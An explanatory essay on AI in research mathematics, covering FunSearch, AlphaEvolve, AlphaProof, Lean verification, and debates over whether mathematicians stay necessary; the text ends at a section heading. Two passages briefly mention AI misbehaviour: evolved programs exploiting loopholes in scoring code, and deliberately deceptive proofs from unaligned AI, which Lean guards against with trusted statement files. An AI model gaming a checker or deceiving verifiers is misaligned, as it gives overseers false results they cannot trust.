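# Will AI assist research mathematicians or replace them?

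## What the question means and how machines produce mathematics

Artificial intelligence now proves theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and mathematicians disagree about what this leaves for them to do. In 2023 and 2024, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast that AI would become a mathematician's co-pilot and co-author. Since September 2026, AI laboratories have released proofs that settle the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, sees the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people understanding and that this one gives none.

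### Five tasks and two roles

Research is several jobs, and a machine may do one of them superbly and another not at all. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its authors, describe a process that runs from picking questions and framing definitions to finding arguments and writing up results for others to judge and use. It divides fairly naturally into five tasks:

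1. Choosing the problem: deciding which question deserves the effort, and stating it precisely.
2. Finding the approach: the idea, construction or analogy from which a proof might start.
3. Proving: working the idea out into a complete argument.
4. Checking: making sure that every step holds and that the theorem is the intended one.
5. Explaining: presenting the result so that others can understand it and build on it.

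A co-pilot is an AI that does parts of the research while a mathematician chooses the problem and guides the mathematics. It is still a co-pilot if it does all of the proving and checking under that guidance. An autonomous researcher is an AI that completes research without mathematical guidance from a person, so it must at least find the approach, prove the result and check it.

An intermediate case is hard to classify. Someone gives a machine a famous open problem (a precisely stated question with no known answer), and the machine solves it without mathematical guidance. A person still chose the problem, and the machine's success doesn't show whether it could have chosen the problem itself.

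### Patterns for a person to explain

The oldest relevant method leaves nearly all the work to people. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) was a collaboration between researchers at the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney. A mathematician starts with a hunch that two descriptions of the same object are related. A computer generates many examples, and a neural network learns to predict one description from the other. If it predicts better than chance, the two are probably related. The researchers then measure how strongly each input affects the prediction, a technique they call attribution, so the mathematician knows which inputs to study. In the paper's toy example, the network predicts a polyhedron's number of faces from its numbers of vertices and edges, its volume and its surface area. Volume and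 surface area turn out not to matter, and the other two inputs give the number of faces through Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2.

The real cases were harder. A knot, to a mathematician, is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and the team suspected an undiscovered link. Their network managed to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature σ, from geometric ones, and attribution singled out three measurements. From these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that every hyperbolic knot K (one whose surrounding space has a certain curved geometry) satisfies

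|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂,

where vol is the volume of that space and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets agreed, and the conjecture was false. The team itself constructed counterexamples from braids of a special form. The theorem they finally proved brings in another geometric quantity that attribution had ranked high, the injectivity radius inj:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³.

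The second case concerned a 40-year-old conjecture in representation theory, the study of symmetry through linear algebra. The conjecture is that certain polynomials can be computed from large unlabeled graphs called Bruhat intervals. Again the network predicted the polynomials well, and attribution pointed to an unexpected class of edges. The mathematicians found that each graph splits into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and a smaller graph of the original type. They proved a formula for one such splitting and conjectured that it works for all of them, which would settle the old conjecture. The formula held in computer checks of about three million intervals, but this doesn't prove that it always works.

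So the machine helped find the approach, and people did the rest. The method also needs a question for which a computer can generate many examples. Geordie Williamson, the Sydney mathematician on the project, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that such work used to take substantial engineering. With language models, he can do in 20 minutes an experiment that two years earlier took two weeks.

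### Programs that evolve

In evolutionary program search, the machine produces the mathematical object itself. The standard example is the cap set, a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added entry by entry, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Geometrically, this means no three points lie on a line. The card game Set is the case n = 4, because each card has four features with three possible values each, and a cap set is a layout with no valid triple. The largest cap set for n = 4 has 20 members. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112.

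Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, attacked the problem with a DeepMind system named FunSearch. The researchers wrote two pieces of code by hand. One scores a candidate by checking that it is a cap set and counting its members. The other is a skeleton that starts from an empty set and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that creates no line. What the skeleton lacks is the rule that assigns priorities, and this is the part that evolves:

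- A language model receives two earlier versions of the rule, sorted by score, and writes a new one.
- The scoring code runs the new program and throws it away if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
- Surviving programs go into a database, from which the system draws the next pair, favouring high scores.

The database is divided into separate "islands" so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Every four hours the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good program found elsewhere. After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 members in dimension 8. According to a 2024 conference talk by Google DeepMind, the earlier record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

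Mathematicians care even more about how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If cₙ is the largest size in dimension n, the growth constant is the limit of cₙ^(1/n). One can multiply small cap sets together to get large ones, so any cap set gives a lower bound for the constant; the 512-member set gives 512^(1/8), about 2.18. Better ways of combining cap sets had already raised the bound to 2.2180, and FunSearch found one that gives 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, saw that it treated the twelve coordinates as four symmetric groups of three, and restricted the search to combinations with that kind of symmetry. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so much of the gain came after the researchers had understood the program.

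*X-evolve* (2025), another search driven by a language model, has since reached 2.2203. In June, Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that taking products of a fixed cap set with itself never gives the best possible growth, because some higher dimension always contains a better cap set. Their construction would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place, but their result holds for every cap set, and a program that scores examples one at a time cannot prove a result that general. In November, Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, used a recursive construction to raise the bound from the 2.22175 that Naslund had announced to more than 2.2292, an improvement more than three times the size of FunSearch's.

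AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, evolves whole files of code instead of a single function and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They mostly had it evolve programs that *search for* a mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, so that one slow call to the language model led to millions of fast trials. In another mode, the program had to work for every size of the problem, which pushes the search towards general formulas. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest.

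AlphaEvolve relied on people to set up its problems and sometimes to advise it. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. The difference is probably in the problems, since a bound from the mathematical literature comes with a number to optimize. Even then, the scoring code needed care, because the evolved programs exploited any loophole in it. Advice also helped a great deal. In one search, for small sets of points in a finite plane, AlphaEvolve did poorly until the researchers told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it. It then found sets of about that size. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system excels when the right combination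 of standard ideas is within reach but nobody has spent the time to find it, and that it is likely the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

In October 2025, Williamson and four other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for Bruhat intervals (the graphs from the 2021 work) with a large value of a certain invariant. AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to five when the number of shuffled items was a power of two. When the mathematicians read those five lines, they recognized enormous hypercubes that they had not asked for and did not know were there.

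### Learning to prove in Lean

Program search yields examples, but a theorem about all cases needs a proof, and the machine needs a way to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. A proof assistant is software that does this by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. Rewriting a proof in such a language is called formalization. Mathematicians and AI laboratories mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. The user sees a list of assumptions and goals and types a short command, called a tactic, such as an instruction to argue by induction. Lean carries out the command and shows what remains to be proved.

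*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that treats formal proof as a game. A position is the current list of assumptions and goals, a move is a tactic, and each move loses a point, so short proofs score best. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how far the proof is from finished, and a search explores the resulting tree. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the system has to prove them all.

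The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from some 300,000 single steps in proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library. Most of its skill came from reinforcement learning, or trial and error. This required far more problems than anyone had formalized, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. Many translations were unfaithful, which did no harm because AlphaProof could still practice on the altered problems. For very hard targets, the system generated simpler or more general variants, trained on those, then returned to the original. On a test set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof solved 39.4% of the problems with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. With 500 chip-days of this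 extra training per problem, it solved 56.1%.

In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts first translated AlphaProof's share of the problems into Lean, which then checked the proofs AlphaProof produced. But Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research keeps adding new ones, and that mathematical taste remained an open question.

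### Reasoning models and agents

In 2025 mathematicians began to get real help from reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. These models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, on any subject, without scoring code or a formal language, but nothing guarantees that the proofs are right. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about 12 hours over three days with ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a popular optimization method always settles on the best value. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that the model kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps. Ryu kept the correct parts, fed them back, and had a proof of a simplified version by the end of the three days and of the full result a few days later. For Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues, a system built on Google's Gemini proved a simple case so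 clearly that they saw how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the system filled in the details, and Vakil wondered afterward whose idea it had been.

Formalization can take over the checking that Ryu did by hand. In an early example from Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found a construction in finite geometry, the reasoning model Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. This succeeded in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

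Agents make such a chain longer and more automatic. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. For example, it writes a piece of a proof, runs Lean, reads the error message and tries again. Teams of agents can also split the work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that if a proof checker tests every piece, one can break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and put them back together without trusting whoever solved them. By early 2026 Aletheia, a DeepMind system, had produced several papers with minimal human intervention, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026).

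### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean has a small core, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however long it is. Because the kernel itself could have bugs, one can also run the same proof through other checkers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians did this with the Riemann proof.

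The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change its meaning, and a valid proof then establishes the wrong theorem. Some proofs might be deliberately deceptive, and Lean's reference manual lists unaligned AI as one possible source. For such cases, it recommends putting the statement in a separate trusted file with the proof left blank. A tool then compares the submitted proof with that file. Somebody still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that they mean what they should, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

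A check also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. A check doesn't explain why a result is true, either. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of it, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

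## The case that mathematicians stay necessary

Two arguments support the view that mathematics will keep needing mathematicians. The argument from ability is that machines lack something people have, such as deep ideas or a sense of which questions matter. The argument from understanding is that mathematics aims at human understanding, so proving theorems isn't enough, however good machines get at it. A better model can refute the first argument but can't refute the second in the same way. Defenders of the second still have to show why people must do the explaining and who would pay them for it.

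Arguments that mathematicians will stay necessary often mix claims about their skills with claims about the goals of mathematics. In October 2026 the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences released a report on which human tasks will remain essential. Tao (2026) shared its summary in a blog post, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. The tasks listed include providing key ideas and assessing the reliability of AI's results, both of which a better machine might take over. They also include developing mathematical understanding, which is a goal as much as a skill.

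### How Tao's forecast changed

Tao has tested AI on his own work for years and publicly reported what he found, so his statements are a good record of how the argument from ability has fared. In June 2023, he wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that the language model GPT-4 could already give a working mathematician hints and promising leads, but it also produced persuasive nonsense that only a line-by-line reading could expose. He expected the AI of 2026 to be a "trustworthy co-author" in research if people used it properly and connected it to tools such as proof checkers and internet search.

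The co-pilot comparison dates from a 2024 interview with Tao, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*. Two founders of xAI had told the interviewer that machines would be better than any human at finding proofs within two or three years. Tao found this timeline a little aggressive. He thought that in three years mathematicians could hand an AI a step of a proof they were stuck on, but people would still direct the work, "at least for now". AI had shown no special talent for breaking a conjecture into easier pieces, which is how most hard proofs begin, and about nine in ten of the connections it suggested between fields were rubbish. It also had too little to learn from, because mathematicians publish successful proofs but not their failed attempts or how they repaired them.

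That September, Tao tried an OpenAI model on difficult problems and said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", according to *Terence Tao*, Nicholson's (2026) write-up for OpenAI's forum. In a January 2025 article on machine-assisted proof in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Tao surveyed machine learning, language models and proof assistants, and was most hopeful about combining them.

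He already had a plan for doing so. According to Quanta Magazine, Tao predicted in 2014 that hundreds of mathematicians would work together on a single project and that computers would check the results. Other prizewinners on the same panel thought this preposterous. Kevin Buzzard, then the most visible champion of formal mathematics, later persuaded him to try Lean. In November 2023 Tao invited volunteers to help formalize a proof he had just finished with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. He split the argument into lemmas of about five lines for the volunteers to claim, and wrote little of the code himself. His next project was to determine, for each pair among 4,694 algebraic laws, whether one implies the other, which gave some 22 million pieces. Under this plan, AI does the easy pieces, Lean checks them, and people do the rest. Tao argues in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues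 AI could bring division of labor to math* that how much AI one can usefully employ depends on how strict the checking is.

Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib initiative, raised doubts about this future from within the Lean community. He pointed out that Tao's fame had drawn the volunteers, and that young mathematicians got little credit for formalization when they applied for jobs.

By March 2026, Tao considered AI "ready for primetime" because it "saves more time than it wastes". Nicholson reports that Tao used it to search the literature, write code and find out quickly whether a wild idea fails. Tao still called the models useful assistants rather than peers, since they seldom came up with deep original ideas. Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026) quotes an interview from a month earlier in which he complained that AI usually gives no good indication of how confident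 it is in an answer.

Tao had planned to give a talk called "Machine Assisted Proof" in May, but recent events changed it so much that he renamed it *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) when he gave it at Caltech in October. In the slides, he acknowledges that AI can now solve many open problems once thought difficult, and that increasingly often the person prompting it needs no special expertise, which goes beyond the role of a co-pilot. But he also said that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved even after massive computation, and that AI did worse on tasks where success is subjective or data is scarce. At Harvard in November, he called mathematics "almost the easiest task for AI to do", but added that AI still couldn't write a good textbook (FAS Current, *In a dark moment for mathematics*).

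The 2023 forecast was about right on timing and, if anything, too cautious about what AI would do alone. The list of things only people could do kept getting shorter. In 2024 it included the idea for a proof, by March 2026 only deep original ideas were left, and in November Tao's example of something only people could do was a textbook. He also came to expect a different kind of mathematics. In an interview that McBurnett quotes, he said that the field was leaving a heroic age for an industrial era of much larger projects, and that some things were being lost.

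### Ideas that training might miss

In 2022 Gowers, who like Tao has won the Fields Medal, started a project to write programs that find proofs the way people do, with a reason for every step, instead of searching through vast numbers of possibilities. People manage without such searches, so it seemed sensible to work out how. Such a program would also explain its proofs as it went along. But large models that search extensively have produced most of the recent breakthroughs.

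Funders have mostly backed collaboration between AI and mathematicians. The expMath programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to build an AI co-author. The AI for Math Fund, with money from the trading firm XTX Markets, pays for tools and datasets that mathematicians can share. The US National Science Foundation supports an institute for computer-aided reasoning led by Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University.

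In March, Avigad warned colleagues in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI would soon be better than they were at proving theorems. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), he argues that AI still lags behind people in coming up with new ideas. Today's models are trained on the entire literature and can try countless variations, so they solve problems that yield to some combination of known techniques. In reinforcement learning, each move is scored only by whether the whole attempt succeeds. Avigad suspects that this produces superhuman cleverness but may miss creativity and strategy.

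Avigad's example is a lecture by Bernhard Riemann. In 1853 Riemann had to offer Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics for a lecture that would qualify him to teach at Göttingen, and Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture introduced the general notion of a manifold, a space that can have any number of dimensions, and showed how to study its geometry from within. Decades later, these ideas were key to Einstein's general relativity. Avigad argues that no reinforcement learning setup could have scored Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were so diffuse and took so long to arrive.

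This is a good objection to one way of training, but it probably proves less than it seems to. Riemann got no score either, and he died before the lecture was published. His judgment must have come from his own thinking and the mathematics he had absorbed, and the models have been trained on that mathematics too, along with the record of how it later developed. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the gap is already closing. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that the systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than quickly carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. Avigad himself allows that AI may soon come up with novel insights. The argument from ability therefore describes current models and needs revising with each new one.

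### Why a proof might not be enough

The argument from understanding is older than language models. The geometer William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed if they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". Yehuda Rav made a related point in 1999 by imagining a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could decide any mathematical question typed into it. Mathematicians would then know which statements are true, but they would lack the methods, constructions and links to other problems that proofs also provide. Enayat (2026) applies Rav's point to AI in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*.

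In 2024 the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published a set of essays on automation in mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh imagined a machine that teaches itself graduate mathematics and is soon running on everyone's computer. Mathematicians value results partly because they are hard, so Venkatesh expected such a machine to change what they consider important. His argument doesn't depend on the machine failing at anything. Michael Harris argued that automation forces mathematicians to reflect on their values, and he has since criticized the technology industry's influence on the field in his newsletter, *Silicon Reckoner*.

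OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof made this a practical question. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which is a valid deduction that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. The two used to come together because nobody could construct an enormously complicated deduction without first having the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. In their terms, OpenAI had supplied an "answer" to the Navier–Stokes question, whereas a "solution" would also have to be intelligible. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, says it wants a proof for the understanding as well as the certainty.

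They are equally critical of the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof. Thurston himself once announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with incomplete proofs, and critics complained that this kind of insight could block a field instead of inspiring it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in their essay on the Riemann proof that intelligible proofs also have an advantage over a computer's certificate, because in principle anyone can work through the argument alone, without trusting someone else's word.

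Avigad describes a project whose members cared mostly about understanding. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize her proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. They wrote a detailed plan and built a team of volunteers, who welcomed contributions from AI companies. One company, Math Inc., went silent and then finished the whole formalization with its agent, Gauss. Avigad considers the finished formalization close to worthless on its own, since nobody had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and build libraries for later work, and they feared that nobody would do this work once the company declared the project done. Math Inc. has since agreed to share credit and help improve the code.

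### Tao's chain from proof to theory

Tao gave his own version of the argument from understanding in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the essay based on it, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians want from research. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, trained students and gave others something to build on, so solved problems were a fair measure of progress toward those other goals. Tao expects AI to break this link, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. AI companies have strong financial reasons to focus on solving problems.

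He then works out, one objection at a time, what it takes for a solved problem to be useful. Unchecked proofs are often wrong, a checked proof may be unreadable, and even a readable one does nothing for the field if nobody takes it up. This gives a chain of five stages:

1. Generation: someone or something produces a proof.
2. Verification: a person or a proof assistant confirms that it is correct.
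3. Exposition: a clear account shows other mathematicians how it works.
4. Acceptance: referees and readers digest the result and use it in their own research.
5. Canonicalization: the field finds the right proof in place of the first one, connects the result to its neighbours and puts it into textbooks.

Tao calls the work from exposition onward proof digestion. It earns less prestige than proving, though he regards canonicalization as the most valuable stage. AI speeds up generation and verification the most, so he predicts that proofs will go from scarce to abundant, with verified proofs accumulating faster than people can write them up, referee them or fit them into a theory. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, so Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion. He also proposes that authors not publish a result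 unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. On this view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if Lean has checked it, and the Riemann proof was at first such a proof.

AI may also harm the supply of good open problems. Willison (2026) quotes a September warning from Tao that people were mining these problems like a non-renewable resource. Even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves.

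Tao recommends starting reform with the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and appeared in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organizations and policymakers. They ask mathematicians, among other things, to disclose their tools, track down the sources of ideas that an AI used without credit, and reserve authorship for humans. The declaration does not bind companies, and De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread view that AI firms have ignored many of its guidelines. Mathematicians have more say over whom they reward. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations" comparable to the credit for new proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that if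 mathematicians want outsiders to believe that their work is more than proof, they should reward the rest of it.

### Could machines explain, too?

The argument is weakest on exposition, because none of its steps requires the explainer to be human. Tao's evidence concerns current AI-written mathematics, which tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new idea, and often fails to place a result in the literature. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the papers that OpenAI released in October "atrociously written" despite their tremendous ideas. But Tao's assumption implies that AI will get much better at exposition. He worries that a perfectly smooth text might then be easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology, that show readers where to slow down. His worry is plausible,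 but people could presumably ask a machine to mark the hard parts.

AI systems have already begun to explain the Riemann proof. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the announcement, Claude, Codex and Gemini had written a 265-page exposition under the direction of Michael Rubinstein of Waterloo. Claude had also drafted a 73-page account for Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State, which identifies every step taken on trust. This is co-pilot work because people directed both projects, even though the AI systems did the writing.

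De Toffoli and Duede anticipate this objection and reply that even if AI supplied intelligible proofs, mathematics would still include developing concepts, asking new questions, unifying distant areas and sustaining communities of scholars. Calegari argues similarly that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures in number theory, would no more finish number theory than the periodic table finished chemistry. Both points are fair, but machines may learn to form concepts and ask questions too, so the argument from understanding again depends on what machines can't do. On its own, it shows only that if the aim is human understanding, some humans must understand the mathematics. They could be readers and students of mathematics that machines discover and explain.

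### Who would pay for understanding

Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers ask whether such people would still have jobs. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, start from what they call the Solved Axiom: any problem that people and AI can solve together, AI can solve alone. They don't believe that this is true today. They grant it anyway, and for good measure they let the AI explain its results better than any person and choose better research directions. Kontorovich even lets all outside funding for human research disappear, and still argues that society will want human experts. His case has three main premises:

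- People capable of deep, extended thought have richer lives on the whole.
- Studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to become capable of it.
- Most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.

If all three hold, students will pay to study with experts, and universities will need to hire and train them. Research papers would no longer show who the experts are, because anyone could have AI produce one. Kontorovich expects departments to rely on talks and questioning instead. He says a deep piece of mathematics takes years to absorb, and that listeners can tell within a few minutes of a job talk if a candidate hasn't done so. Koberda worries that this would favour fluent and confident speakers, and neither of them has a good remedy.

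The argument depends mostly on its premise about learning from people. Kontorovich's main evidence is that children disliked remote lessons during the COVID-19 pandemic and that massive online courses failed. Both involved human teachers on a screen, so they are weak evidence about a machine that can outdo every human teacher. Koberda asks why such a machine couldn't also become better company than most people. He also asks why, once AI has explored every path, students should seek a richer life in mathematics rather than somewhere else. His own answer is that people must understand important fields well enough to evaluate what machines do in them. Kontorovich accepts this, but a reason for society to pay for experts isn't evidence that it will.

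Even if the argument works, it only supports keeping some people who understand and teach mathematics, and doesn't establish how many. Avigad is less comfortable about funding, because mathematics departments depend heavily on courses for engineers, business students and computer scientists, who may soon need to learn how to use AI instead. He thinks the field would struggle if it defended mathematics only as a source of enjoyment. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) sees the real danger of replacement as the possibility that other disciplines could turn to AI for the guidance they now seek from mathematics. He proposes that mathematicians develop new uses of AI themselves, including ways to find patterns and explore data, which the race to prove famous conjectures has crowded out.

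Kontorovich trusts competition to correct universities that cut their mathematicians, because he expects those that keep them to do better. Koberda replies that the correction could take decades, and that if enough universities cut their mathematics departments in the meantime, there may be nobody left to teach the next generation.

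## The case for autonomous discovery, and how much was human work

In September 2026 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded that machines had surpassed humans at proving theorems. In November he wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that mathematicians would probably need years to reconstruct the ideas in the apparent proof, because they "move only at biological speeds", and he wondered how many more such results would arrive in the meantime.

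The companies make similar claims. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces "the next period of AI progress". In May a Google DeepMind team wrote that its best agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős problems are the many questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, now collected in an online database. Among the start-ups, Harmonic says it is building mathematical superintelligence, and Axiom Math says it is building an AI mathematician. Math Inc. is best known for formalizing existing proofs, such as the sphere-packing one, but that work gives little evidence about whether a machine can find a proof itself.

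Better evidence comes from results that needed little expert help. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of papers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports a total of 377 results, most from a single prompt, which gave mathematicians little chance to guide the work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because AI now does. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous problems solved in each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The count is rough because Pagel compiled it from Wikipedia with Claude's help and included a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem.

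"With AI" can also mean anything from a literature search to a complete proof. People and machines divided the five research tasks very differently across the four cases that drew the most attention.

| Case | Choosing | Approach | Proving | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | People | People, in older papers | People, in older papers | People | People |
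| Unit distances, May 2026 | People | AI | AI | People | AI, then people |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | People | AI, close to a human programme | AI | AI and Lean | AI |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | People | Both | Mostly AI | AI and Lean, then people | Only begun |

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a database of Erdős problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which found solutions that people had already published and Bloom had missed.

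Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem AI had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in a 1977 paper. In January a team led by DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures the database listed as open and found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones.

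That month Barreto and Price did get a new result, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728, a question about divisibility. Harmonic's system Aristotle checked the logic, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The pair's main trick was to describe a problem to the model as easier than it was, which gave it little mathematical guidance. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets. So the model probably did the research here, although on a minor question. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics* that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature, including in some of the pair's other solutions.

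### A new construction for unit distances

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

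The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before. In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians vouched for the proof and gave a streamlined version. Timothy Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto called it "a really impressive piece of work". Tsimerman announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

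Mathematicians could use this proof straight away. Within weeks they had substantially improved on the result, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers's later observation that the model relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he doesn't think any human should get credit for the solution itself. This seems right, since human proofs also build on other people's work. Of the four results, this one has the best claim to be autonomous research, though people chose the problem.

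OpenAI named only itself as the author and has left human names off its results since then. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while DeepMind's researchers still sign their own papers. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, points out that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and taking responsibility for mistakes. Readers can't tell from a company's name on a paper who, if anyone, did each of these.

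### Navier–Stokes and the programme behind it

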